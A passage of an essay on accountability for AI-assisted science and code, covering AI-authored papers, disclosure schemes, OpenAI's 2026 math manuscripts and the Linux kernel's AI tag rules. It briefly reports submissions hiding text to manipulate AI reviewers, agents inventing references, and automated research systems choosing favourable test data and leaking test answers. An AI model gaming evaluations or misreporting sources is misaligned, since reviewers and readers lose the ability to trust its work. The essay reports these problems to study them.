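- C: AI did 50–95%.
- D: AI did at least 95%.

Authors chose band D for all four stages in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this to suggest that better papers tended to involve people more, but the evidence is thin. With 48 accepted papers, the difference is about four papers, and the share in which AI did most of the work at every stage was nearly the same (56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers). The bands are also authors' own estimates.

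An automated check searched the web for every reference and found at least one suspicious reference in 142 of the 253 papers. Some authors reported that a high proportion of their agent's references were invented or barely relevant. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) finds that references from a leading 2026 model are almost all correct, so this fault may be becoming less common. But in 2025 more than half of the teams had apparently submitted a paper without checking that all its sources existed, although the rules allowed human co-authors to check.

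Two submissions contained text intended to manipulate the AI reviewers. The organisers rejected both, but they could hardly have punished an AI first author. To deal with honest mistakes, the conference published all papers and reviews and invited readers to point out errors. Its guidance on errors does not require anyone to correct them.

Listings and citations could also easily hide an AI's authorship. One of the three best-paper winners, which simulated a job market with AI agents, had an AI as its first author. Agents4Science (2025) lists it under four human names only, and Bianchi and colleagues cite it as "Terragni, S. et al.", after the first of the four.

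### Rachel So

Monperrus and colleagues created an AI author named Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar", and published more than ten papers under that name between March and October 2025, mostly about AI in academic publishing. A script using ScholarQA, a system that summarises research literature, produced the early papers, and an agent based on Claude 4.5 produced the later ones. Journals and preprint servers did not allow AI authors, so the team put the papers on an ordinary web server, where Google Scholar found them. The team also created a Google Scholar profile for So.

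On August 16, 2025, the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited So to review a manuscript, apparently unaware that So was not a person. Monperrus and colleagues declined the invitation and chose not to tell the editor what So was. Ten days later, a bachelor's thesis from a Swedish university cited one of So's papers. The team doubts the student knew what So was.

Every paper carried a disclosure that begins "Rachel So is an AI scientist" and says "she" focuses on how AI affects science and publishing. A human researcher who studies AI could use the same words. The team considered the name "Rachel AI-Generated" but rejected it because the stigma attached to AI would have reduced So's impact, which they wanted to measure. They acknowledge the tension between formal disclosure and what readers notice.

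One citation in a student's thesis is weak evidence that scientists accept AI authors. The invitation to review is stronger evidence, because it shows that a journal can recruit a reviewer without checking that the reviewer exists. If So had accepted, the manuscript's authors might have received a review that nobody was accountable for.

Monperrus and colleagues' own paper follows the ordinary rules. Its acknowledgements state that Claude 4.5 drafted sections and that the human authors reviewed everything and "take full responsibility". However, it cites So's papers several times, including as a source on publishers' policies, which would break ICMJE's rule against citing AI authors.

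### An identifier for AI scientists

Researchers can register for an ORCID iD, a 16-digit number that links them to their publications even if others share their name, but its terms restrict it to people. Two members of the team later proposed an equivalent for AI systems, the AI Contributor Identifier, to tell AI authors from human ones. Vidal and Monperrus (2026) describe it in *AICID*, dated July 1, and have built an early prototype.

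Each record would be public and would contain:

- the identifier and the date of its creation;
- the agent's name and type;
- the underlying model and its version;
- the human operator, with that person's ORCID iD;
- links to the agent's papers, datasets and software.

Only the agent's operator, the person who runs it, can register it, and must log in with a valid ORCID iD to authorise the record. A journal could ask for the agent's identifier at submission and store it with the paper. Unlike a no-reply address in a Git commit, the record would let an editor find the operator, whom Vidal and Monperrus regard as the responsible party, if the data later turned out to be invented.

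The operator also decides when a changed agent counts as a new author. One operator might register a new identifier for each new model, while another might keep the old one because the change seems minor. Two papers under one identifier could therefore come from very different systems, although the record should show the model's version. Vidal and Monperrus want a nonprofit, with publishers, universities and AI developers on its board, to run the registry and settle disputes.

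The link to a person is only as reliable as ORCID's checks, and someone can register by confirming an email address. Vidal and Monperrus acknowledge that AI identities have obtained identifiers from existing systems. The incentives are a bigger problem. Vidal and Monperrus promise publishers, among other benefits, the ability to reject AI-authored manuscripts automatically, which gives an operator who wants to publish a good reason not to register. The proposal would work best at venues that welcome AI authors and could require an identifier.

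Even an honest record does not show what the operator has done. An operator whose agent writes thirty papers a month has agreed to be named, but may not have read any of them. Agreeing to be named is enough to make the operator a guarantor in Smith's sense, but not in Rennie and colleagues' sense, which requires checking.

### What disclosure schemes ask for

Most journals will probably keep AI off the byline and rely on disclosure, which authors seldom provide. Mirończuk cites a study by He and Bu in which about 70% of journals had policies on AI but only about 0.1% of the papers published since 2023 contained an explicit disclosure. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025. Lepori and colleagues cite estimates that a quarter to a third of papers in some fields already involved AI assistance.

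Authors may have good reason not to disclose that they used AI. In an experiment with 402 American adults, which Mirończuk also describes, participants trusted a researcher less and expected less accurate work if the researcher had delegated a task to a language model rather than a doctoral student. They were not told whether anyone had checked the model's output. Scientists might judge differently, but an author who fears this reaction will be tempted to write a vague disclosure or none at all.

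Several schemes are meant to replace "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" with a more useful disclosure. GAIDeT classifies the research tasks that authors delegate to AI. DAISY is a form that takes authors through different kinds of AI use. It builds on an earlier framework with headings such as methodology, data analysis and translation. Xexéo's proposal, published in April 2026, describes a text on several separate scales, which he calls facets.

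| Scheme | What the author describes | What the author has to state |
|---|---|---|
| GAIDeT | Tasks given to AI | The broad kind of task, the specific task and the degree of human oversight |
| DAISY | AI use in the paper as a whole | Answers to a form, by category of use |
| Xexéo's core version | Any unit from the whole document to one paragraph | How far AI or other editing changed the text, how the text came about and how thoroughly anyone reviewed it |
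| Xexéo's extended version | The same units | Also why the author used AI, who directed the process and what records exist |

According to Xexéo, tests of DAISY with authors showed that a structured form can make disclosures more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable. His own scheme is more detailed but has no comparable test. He demonstrates it by rating his own article. The process reorganised the whole text (Form 4), which came out of a long conversation with an AI (Generation 4), and a person reviewed all of it (Evaluation 3). The AI helped with the ideas as well as the prose (Intent 4), the author guided it (Control 2), and some of the prompts or excerpts are available (Traceability 2). The byline has one human name and does not show the AI's role.

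The scheme helps accountability most by separating review from generation. A paragraph that an AI wrote and an expert checked may be safer than one that a tired researcher wrote and nobody checked. But an E3 rating shows only that a person reviewed the text, not who that person was. In a paper with twelve authors, readers would still need Mo's list of who verified what.

Detailed disclosure also takes time. Xexéo warns that authors may tire of the ratings, apply them inconsistently or give a false impression of precision, so he offers a shorter core version. Resnik and Hosseini, whose proposal Mirończuk summarises, would reduce the burden by requiring disclosure only if the use of AI was intentional and substantial, for example if it produced evidence that affected the conclusions. Disclosure would be optional for editing or brainstorming and unnecessary for incidental phrasing suggestions.

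All of these schemes depend on authors telling the truth. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors also publish evidence. It treats AI use as a research object that others can inspect, like a dataset, and asks for the model's settings, the prompts, the outputs and a record of human edits. Mo describes one reason to want such logs. Researchers who examined two automated research systems found faults such as favourable choices of test data and leaks of test answers into training. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and the researchers needed the logs and code to find them. However, logs can contain confidential material, and Binkyte and colleagues had to redact parts of their own.

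### Disclosure and judgment

In an article published on October 23, 2026, Mirończuk argues that even a complete and truthful disclosure of what the model did leaves out the most important information, which is whether the author understands the resulting claims and can justify and defend them. Mirończuk calls this ability authorial warrant. A practical test is whether the author can reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim without treating the model's output as sufficient justification.

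How much this matters depends on how the author used the output. Suppose a biologist asks a model for papers on a subject, reads each one and searches elsewhere for others. Mirończuk calls this routine delegation, because the biologist still decides which papers count. If she instead lets the model choose the important papers and builds her argument on that choice, she has delegated part of her judgment, which he calls cognitive delegation. A statement that she "used AI to find literature" would be true in both cases.

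Mirończuk does not object to cognitive delegation as long as the author evaluates the result suitably. The biologist could let an agent choose a statistical test and write the code for it. She would not need to be able to write that code herself, but she should test it and be able to explain why the method suits her data. If she can only tell a reviewer that the model recommended the method, she lacks warrant for the result, even if she filled in the disclosure form carefully.

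Requiring warrant answers Levy better than COPE's statement does, because warrant applies to particular claims. The geneticist needs it for the genetics and can leave the statistics to a colleague. Mirończuk thinks a model cannot have warrant for any claim, because it cannot understand or defend one. That is the most disputable step in his argument, since current models can produce a competent defence of many claims. His other reason, that a model is not the kind of agent that can bear responsibility, does not depend on how well it argues.

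Warrant is also only part of accountability. The biologist might explain her method perfectly and still refuse to correct the paper when someone finds a mistake. And because each contributor needs warrant only for their own claims, a paper could satisfy Mirończuk's standard even if no one answers for the whole paper.

Journals cannot verify warrant with a form. Mirończuk suggests they could ask authors to confirm that they followed sound practices, but admits that an author who would lie about using AI could lie about this too. He puts more trust in questions that authors must answer themselves, whether in a thesis defence, replies to reviewers or a live conversation without access to a model. Replies to reviewers are the weakest of these checks, since an author can ask a model to write them. Live answers are harder to fake, but questioning authors live takes an expert's time, and nobody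 has yet tested whether it would be effective or fair.

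## OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

Mathematicians already expect authors to have something close to Mirończuk's warrant. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), describes the norm that authors should understand the argument in their paper, have checked it themselves and "take full responsibility for the content". When the result is important, they also give talks where colleagues can question them. AGMAI's members are nine prominent researchers, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an external advisory board. AGMAI states that its members work unpaid and independently of any AI company.

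The group published its recommendations on September 29, 2026, after OpenAI had reported that an internal model had produced many significant results. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by this model, which was not available to the public. The manuscripts cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. For many of these proofs, then, a person may have done little more than choose the problem.

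### A company as guarantor

OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, attributes the results to "an internal frontier model", gives "OpenAI" as its own author and names no employee. It does not say whether anyone read the proofs before publication. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to some of the results, reports a warning in the repository's README file that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification. Some come with a formalisation, a version of the proof that a computer can check, but "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The disclosure is honest but leaves readers to find out which results have issues.

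OpenAI had released ten other results in August, described in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's response to critics of that release: "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results". By taking responsibility, the company became a guarantor in Smith's sense. It can correct a paper and pay experts to study it, and it may lose some of its reputation if the paper is wrong.

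But a mathematician stuck on page 40 of a proof needs someone who can explain why the next step works, and a spokesperson can't do that. The model might have been able to, but outsiders had no access to it.

AGMAI had planned for this situation. It said that a mathematician who fully understands a result should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands the result yet, the company must make sure that human understanding follows, and should help pay for that work without directing it. AGMAI's more specific requests drew on over 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. The table compares some of these requests with what OpenAI did, according to its announcement and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

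| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Deposit the results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Posted on OpenAI's own GitHub page, while it looks into alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Done for ten results |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number of problems attempted |
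| Formalise the proofs as far as possible | Done for many, with more to follow |
| Fund work to understand the results | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "The beginning, not the completion", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*. The description also fits accountability for the release, since OpenAI put its name to the results at once but left most of the explaining for later.

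### The sign error

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours after posting them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the two others depended on. One of the withdrawn papers, on a question in algebraic geometry, is in a folder dated September 18. If the model finished the paper that day, OpenAI had it for 18 days before publication without catching the problem.

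OpenAI publicly acknowledged the error, whoever spotted it. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that OpenAI attached an explanation to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and replaced an outdated reference. A spokesperson said that the company welcomes scrutiny and withdraws papers that it cannot fix.

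Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is a small share, and Leech and colleagues regard the repairs as normal for advanced mathematics. But the count includes only mistakes found on the first day, when few people could have read more than a handful of the papers, so it is weak evidence of how many errors remain.

The withdrawals also show how far one error can spread when a model's papers build on each other. Another manuscript in the release concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can always determine if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that its 62-page proof relies on two other results from the same release, and that no one had confirmed either by October 10. A mathematician vouching for the proof would therefore have to vouch for those results too.

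OpenAI controls the repository, which made corrections quick but also lets the company decide what the public record contains. The company keeps a list of changes, and people who downloaded the files can compare versions, but the owner of a GitHub repository can rewrite its history or delete it. AGMAI asked for a repository that gives every paper a permanent identifier and records later changes. Someone who had built on a withdrawn result could then still look up the original version.

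OpenAI has therefore explained and corrected its mistakes, which are two of the three parts of accountability. The third, bearing the consequences, is harder to assess. A young mathematician who withdrew three papers in a day might struggle to find a job, but for OpenAI the embarrassment was probably minor compared with the publicity. Mathematicians cannot fire a company, but they can refuse to work with it. On October 7 a group of professional mathematicians called the Human Mathematics Association (人类数学协会) urged colleagues to refuse to work with OpenAI, 金融界 reports. In its statement, the group objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that posting over 700 documents at once was a display of power. Fields Medalist Terence Tao reposted the statement.

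### What a computer-checked proof settles

The formalisations in OpenAI's repository are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules, so it rejects a proof that depends on a wrong sign. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on whether anyone understands it.

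Lean can therefore take over part of a guarantor's work. Readers normally trust a long proof because its authors and perhaps a referee say they checked it. With a Lean proof, they can run the check themselves and don't need anyone's word for the individual steps. They still need to know that the statement means what they think it means. Lean accepts this short proof:

```lean
theorem difference (a b : Nat) (h : a < b) : a - b = 0 :=
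  Nat.sub_eq_zero_of_le (Nat.le_of_lt h)
```

The first line states that if *a* and *b* are natural numbers and *a* is smaller than *b*, then *a* − *b* is 0. The proof is correct because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives and subtraction stops at zero, whereas in ordinary arithmetic 3 − 5 is −2. If someone presented this as a theorem about ordinary subtraction, the mistake would be that person's, and no proof checker would find it.

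Somebody has to read the statement and its definitions, which takes much less time than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that the August release includes a file listing its twelve main results and the axioms each one uses. A reader can check the translation into Lean by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The same file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so a reader has nobody to ask about the review.

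Some of the formal statements are easier to check than others. One October manuscript is a 199-page proof of a result about the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, so "there's little room for rigging". Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check. Other theorems need definitions that aren't in any library yet, and an error in one of those definitions could change the theorem's meaning. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

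They also found that only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. For the rest, readers depend on people to find mistakes. A proof can also be complete in Lean except for some standard results that it assumes. AGMAI asks companies to disclose this, since the conclusion is then only as reliable as those results.

The same limits apply to ordinary software. If Ana Ruiz's company had a Lean proof that every invoice total equals the sum of its rounded items, the customer whose contract says to round only the total would still pay too much. Ruiz would still have to answer for the choice of rule, though no longer for whether the code follows it.

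Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry attended a summit at Harvard later in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof "should supplement existing mathematical practice" and that experts in each subject guide the libraries of formal mathematics. Existing practice includes crediting earlier authors, which Lean does not enforce.

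### Credit for earlier work

A Lean proof doesn't require a bibliography, and its file shows which formal definitions and theorems it uses but not who first had the idea behind a step. AGMAI therefore asks companies to search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently.

The bibliographies of the October manuscripts contain 16,576 references to the work of 9,399 people, according to DePue's *Cited by AGI*. Tao has 103 citations in 46 manuscripts. These counts don't show whether the model cites the right papers for the right ideas. A manuscript could list forty works in its introduction and leave out the one whose method it uses. In its announcement, OpenAI promised better citations in future releases.

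Critics of the August results had already questioned whether OpenAI followed academic norms. Scientific American quotes one of them, Fournier-Facio, who argued that the company now takes part fully in high-level research and should meet the same academic standards as mathematicians. A company spokesperson said OpenAI was already meeting those standards and planned small updates to the paper that week.

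Suppose a committee of outside experts examines a computer-checked proof. They accept the proof but find that the manuscript does not credit the earlier work whose method it uses.

The two findings are compatible because missing citations do not make a proof less correct. Checking the proof's logic cannot reveal them, so finding them requires people who know the field well enough to recognise whose work the proof uses.

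Missing credit harms readers as well as the earlier researchers. When a model writes a proof, the researchers who developed the underlying method may be the best people to explain a difficult part of it. Proper citations would lead readers to them. But these researchers have no duty to answer for a proof they did not write, even if it cites them.

In this example the committee and the company share the job of a guarantor as Rennie and colleagues defined it. The committee's members have checked the proof and put their names to a judgment, but only the company can correct the paper and add the missing credit. If the company acts on the committee's findings, this arrangement is more useful to readers than an unexamined manuscript with a company's name on it.

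### Authors who vouch for a model's proof

When a mathematician fully understands a model's result and publishes it in the usual way, as AGMAI recommends, the same person can both check and correct the paper. Suppose three computer scientists ask a model for a faster algorithm for planning delivery routes. The model supplies the main ideas, and the three publish the algorithm and its proof under their own names.

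The paper states that the ideas for the proof came from the model and that the human authors' part was to check the proof, simplify it and explain it clearly.

In CRediT's terms, the model did most of the Conceptualization and Methodology, while the authors did the Validation and much of the writing. It is debatable whether the authors' share deserves authorship, but it prepared them very well to answer questions. People who simplify a proof usually have to work out which parts are necessary, so they can probably explain it better than someone who only checked each step. Anyone who doubts a step can ask the three authors, whose reputations will suffer if they cannot answer.

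The weakness of this arrangement is that other papers will cite the three authors by name, and someone who sees only the citation will assume they had the ideas. Their statement corrects that impression for people who open the paper. kody-w's name on the Gastown commit was similarly misleading, but kody-w had not read the code.

OpenAI could have held back each of its 722 manuscripts until a mathematician was ready to check and explain it in this way. But most would probably still be unpublished, and AGMAI wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible. As a compromise based on AGMAI's two routes for publication, OpenAI could release a manuscript at once, label it as not yet understood by anyone, and remove the label only when a named mathematician has worked through it and agreed to take responsibility for it.

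That would require mathematicians willing to spend weeks or months on a proof that a company's model has already found. This is currently risky for a young researcher, because universities mainly reward new results. Harvard CMSA recommends that universities change their incentives as the value of different kinds of scholarly work shifts. If checking and explaining a machine's proof counted towards a job, more people could take the risk of putting their names to one.

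## The Linux kernel's sign-off rule and its AI tag

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have long required people to put their names to code that they may not have written. Anyone can propose a change by emailing a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The maintainer of the relevant part of the kernel (a subsystem) reviews the patch and passes it on if it is good enough. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, merges the patches that maintainers have collected into the official version. Since 2004, the people who pass a patch along have added a Signed-off-by line to it, and in 2026 the project wrote down how that rule applies when an AI wrote the patch.

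### The certificate of 2004

In March 2003 the SCO Group, a software company, sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put code from Unix, which SCO said it owned, into Linux. Kernel developers could rebut many of SCO's claims about where code came from, but they had to search mailing lists from as far back as 1992 to do it. In May 2004 Torvalds proposed that people should record the origin of each patch as they handled it. The result was the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that developers agree to when they sign off. A signer certifies one of the first three clauses below, and also clause (d), which a later version added:

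- (a) The signer created the change, wholly or partly, and has the right to submit it under the open-source licence given in the file.
- (b) The change builds on earlier work that, to the best of the signer's knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence allows the signer to submit the modified version.
- (c) Someone who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave the change directly to the signer, who has not altered it.
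- (d) The signer understands that the contribution is public and that others may keep and redistribute the record of it, including the signer's personal details, indefinitely.

None of these clauses concerns code quality. A developer can truthfully sign off on a patch that causes crashes, as long as they have the right to submit it.

Clause (c) turns single signatures into a chain. Suppose Ana Ruiz, the invented programmer with the invoice fault, also fixes a bug in the driver for her laptop's fan. She signs under clause (a) and emails the patch to Ida Holm, an equally invented maintainer of fan drivers, who signs under clause (c) and adds it to her own repository. The commit message then ends like this:

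```
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Ida Holm <ida@example.com>
```

The lines follow the order in which people handled the patch. When Torvalds merges Holm's repository, he doesn't add his name to Ruiz's commit, since that would change its ID, but Git records the merge as his. If a company claims to own the fix, the sign-offs can be traced back to Ruiz. If the fan stops, a user can write to Ruiz or Holm, and if both have left, the user can find the current maintainers in a list in the kernel's source code.

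The lines are still plain text, and Git adds one automatically if a developer types two extra characters. Nobody checks whether Ruiz's employer owns what she writes in the evenings. But the kernel project does refuse anonymous contributions, and Holm must be willing to put her own name after Ruiz's, so she has a reason to care who Ruiz is.

### The debate of 2025

In June 2025 Sasha Levin, the developer whose "dont" correction appeared earlier, gave a conference talk about using a large language model (LLM) to write a kernel patch. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports that this surprised some developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch. Jonathan Corbet edits LWN, a news site about Linux, and maintains the kernel's documentation.

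David Alan Gilbert then suggested a Generated-by tag to disclose patches from any code-generating tool, AI or not. Levin wanted to use an existing tag, Co-developed-by. That tag normally requires the co-developer to sign off too, so he specified that the model should not sign off. Other developers preferred a new tag, Assisted-by.

Some maintainers thought this was premature. Vlastimil Babka and Lorenzo Stoakes wanted a policy for people before anyone configured the tools, because merging Levin's files would suggest that the kernel welcomed AI-written patches. David Hildenbrand expected to deal with contributors who couldn't explain their code and would pass his questions to the model that wrote it. Mark Brown replied that people would use the tools whatever the rules were, so it was better to encourage them to be open about it.

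They also disagreed about where the information should go. Konstantin Ryabitsev wanted it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. In reply to Gilbert's proposal, he argued that naming a tool reveals little about how somebody used it. Jakub Kicinski considered the information relevant only during review, and thought a permanent tag would just be free advertising. But Kees Cook came to think that a tag would help if anyone needed to find every patch from a particular tool. Steven Rostedt mentioned patterns of bugs, and Laurent Pinchart mentioned copyright problems. In 2025 most developers agreed with Cook, Rostedt and Pinchart. Fourteen months later the project switched to Ryabitsev's position, for much the same reasons that he and Kicinski had given.

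The sign-off caused less disagreement. When Michal Hocko asked how a maintainer could know whether a model's code infringed copyright, Levin answered that this was what the submitter's sign-off was for. Rostedt proposed documenting that a sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix it. Al Viro said that every patch, wherever it came from, needs somebody "able to handle active questioning" about it.

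Kernel maintainers discussed AI again at their annual summit in December. A few days later, members of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of ten respected kernel developers with no formal authority, took audience questions. *Questions for the Technical Advisory Board* (Alden, 2026) reports that Levin said the experiences people shared at the summit were mostly positive, with some concerns. He thought AI was changing too quickly for a firm policy. Rostedt said most conversations had ended in favour of waiting.

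### The rule that came with Linux 7.0

The Linux kernel's change history contains guidelines on tool-generated content, dated January 20, 2026, that the whole board wrote together. Torvalds merged the new policies on February 10, in time for Linux 7.0, according to a history log of the kernel's AI document.

The Linux kernel document *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add Signed-off-by lines, because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign off personally and take "full responsibility for the contribution". Only the licence requirement comes from the DCO. The duties to review the code and answer for it are additional and make the submitter a guarantor in Rennie and colleagues' sense.

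The same document asked for disclosure in a set format, with the tool, the model's version and any specialised analysis programs. Its example was:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

Coccinelle and sparse are older, non-AI programs that transform or check C code. In November 2025, Levin said that recording the model version would show which models worked well. He added that agents would read the instructions themselves, so the extra detail should not burden authors.

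The board's guidelines, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, ask for more than a tag. Contributors should state which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected and how they tested the result. If a few short prompts produced most of the code, contributors should include them. Spelling corrections, code completion and mechanical renaming are exempt. Contributors should not send a patch they cannot defend, and maintainers may reject such a patch without a detailed review.

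Under these rules, Ruiz could ask Claude Code to fix her fan driver, but she would have to read the fix, add an Assisted-by line and sign off on the commit. The commit would then record that Claude Code helped and that Ruiz agreed to take responsibility for the fix.

### July 2026

Developers began to question the tag within five months. On July 1 Christian Brauner, who maintains part of the kernel's file system code, asked why anyone needed to know which assistant a contributor had used. Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons from the earlier discussions. The tag would let developers find possibly affected commits if a court ruled against a model over copyright, or if a model turned out to introduce a certain kind of security flaw more often. He declined to guess whether the tag would ever prove useful for either purpose.

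The next day Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement in a patch titled *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. The copy tested by syzbot, an automated system that looks for kernel bugs, deleted 32 lines from two documents. Layton argued that not everybody used the tag, that it advertised proprietary products, and that no one had made clear what the information was for. He added that he had no strong preference about keeping the tag but wanted to know how people intended to use it.

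Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases and several driver subsystems, replied, "No, please do not do this." He said the tag was already useful on many of the patches he received, because he then knew to review them as AI-assisted work. He did not care which model it named. If he suspected that someone had left the tag out, he could ask, and "if they lie, well, that's on them". This is a reasonable defence of an unenforceable rule, because the rule gives maintainers grounds to ask directly, and lying in response is worse than forgetting a tag.

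Pinchart also used the information to decide how and how soon to review a patch, but he needed only a readable note for that when the patch arrived, not a tag. Layton therefore suggested using the cover letter, where people could explain more precisely what the AI had done. Stoakes (2026) objected that a standard tag is easier to see and search for than "vague paragraphs".

It was also unclear how much help required a tag. Burkov (2026) listed seven ways in which a developer might use AI and explained which he disclosed:

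| What the developer does | Burkov's view |
|---|---|
| Has an AI write the patch from one prompt | Tag |
| Has an AI write the patch, then reviews every line | Tag |
| Explores possible designs with an AI, then writes the patch by hand | No tag so far |
| Debugs or reproduces a fault with an AI, then writes the fix by hand | No tag so far |
| Asks an AI to review a patch written by hand | No tag so far |
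| Uses an AI to research existing code | No tag needed |
| Learns something from the AI overview in a Google search | No tag needed |

Burkov thought tagging the three middle cases would put the tag on nearly every patch and make it meaningless, though he was willing to tag them if others wanted it. The board's guidelines ask contributors to mention any tool that found the problem, which suggests he should have disclosed at least some of these cases. Many other developers were probably guessing, since even a careful one who had read the rules was unsure.

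Hildenbrand (2026) pointed out that he learned little from the tag even when contributors used it correctly. He cared about how they had used an LLM, which the tag didn't show, and he couldn't tell from a missing tag whether they had used one at all. According to a message from Stoakes, Pinchart later offered to support a version with a comment, such as `Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases`. Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026) saw no value in the tag and preferred a rule that a human must either write each patch or review and modify it. He would have rejected purely machine-generated patches, apart from trivial ones such as spelling fixes.

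On July 22 Corbet posted Brauner's compromise, which kept the tag but replaced the model's name with "LLM". He was nervous about setting policy without a consensus, and said that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before applying them. Ryabitsev replied with a format he had been trying, `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. It resembles a very short CRediT statement and would have addressed Hildenbrand's complaint, but Ryabitsev did not ask to include it in that version.

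Torvalds merged the shorter tag into the Linux kernel on August 20, for version 7.3. Corbet called it a "(hopefully) consensus change" in his summary, but it lasted less than three months.

### The decision in Prague

Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that maintainers met again in Prague on October 8, 2026 and decided to remove the requirement. The headline is misleading because maintainers "still want to know about how a patch was created", according to LWN's account of the summit, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). They agreed that contributors should explain this in the cover letter and that the permanent change history did not need it.

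Levin, who had proposed disclosure rules in 2025, wrote the patch that removed this one. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) summarises his evidence. Linux 7.3 had gathered 18,533 commits, not counting merges, by its seventh release candidate (a pre-release test version). About 10% had an Assisted-by tag, though developers believed AI use was much wider. Many contributors did not know about the requirement and others deliberately ignored it, so maintainers could not conclude anything from a missing tag.

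Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. In July he had wanted to "get people to follow" the rule, and the figures suggested this had not worked. Pinchart still thought the project should state clear expectations about AI, even if some contributors ignored them.

Torvalds objected angrily to telling people not to use AI for particular tasks. By the same logic, he wrote, the project could forbid compilers and make developers write assembly code to prove that they understood their programs. He expected people to understand what they were doing, whatever tools they used. This is a good argument against a ban, but it has little bearing on disclosure, because a contributor who must name a tool can still use it. The kernel's developers have asked people to name Coccinelle for years, and no one has taken that as a ban.

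Linuxiac noted on October 16 that nobody had merged the removal yet, but by November 5 the current Linux kernel documentation no longer contained the section on attribution. The instructions for agents that fix bugs no longer require an Assisted-by tag but still prohibit signing off. The ban on agents' signatures and the list of the submitter's duties are unchanged from Linux 7.0.

The board's guidelines still include the request for disclosure, and Linuxiac reported that they would stay as they were. A reply to Layton's patch had pointed out the request in July and suggested that the AI document mention it too, with a link. The current document links to the guidelines but doesn't mention disclosure, so a hurried reader could miss the request. The guidelines also still specify "cover letters and changelogs" as the place for this information, although the maintainers in Prague agreed that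 it need not go in changelogs, the explanations that become part of each commit. A contributor who follows the guidelines will therefore leave a more permanent disclosure than the maintainers now want.

### What the 10% figure shows

If 10% of commits had the tag, roughly 1,850 did. That rate would be poor for a rule that developers believed applied to far more commits, but far better than the about 0.1% that He and Bu found in scientific papers.

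Levin's figure also understates how many contributors disclosed AI use, because it counts tags in the finished history and at least one maintainer removed them before they got there. According to another exchange on the list, whole subsystems had started to suppress the tags. The count would also miss developers who shared Burkov's reading of the rule and had used AI only to debug or explore designs.

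We also don't know how many of the 18,533 commits needed a tag. The belief that AI use is "much wider" is plausible, but it doesn't give a rate of compliance. If AI had written 20% of the patches, half of the AI-written ones would have had the tag, compared with one in eight if it had written 80%.

The evidence is still good enough to support Levin's point. A maintainer who receives an untagged patch can't assume that a person wrote it, and one who treats it as safer may check it less carefully than it deserves. Babka had made the related argument in July, in a passage Stoakes quotes, that if maintainers give tagged patches less attention or a lower priority, they penalise the contributors who disclose, "so obviously they won't" disclose. Pinchart replied in the same discussion that he hoped most people who knew the rule would follow it anyway. He added that supporters of AI tools claim such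 large gains in speed that they could surely bear a small delay in review.

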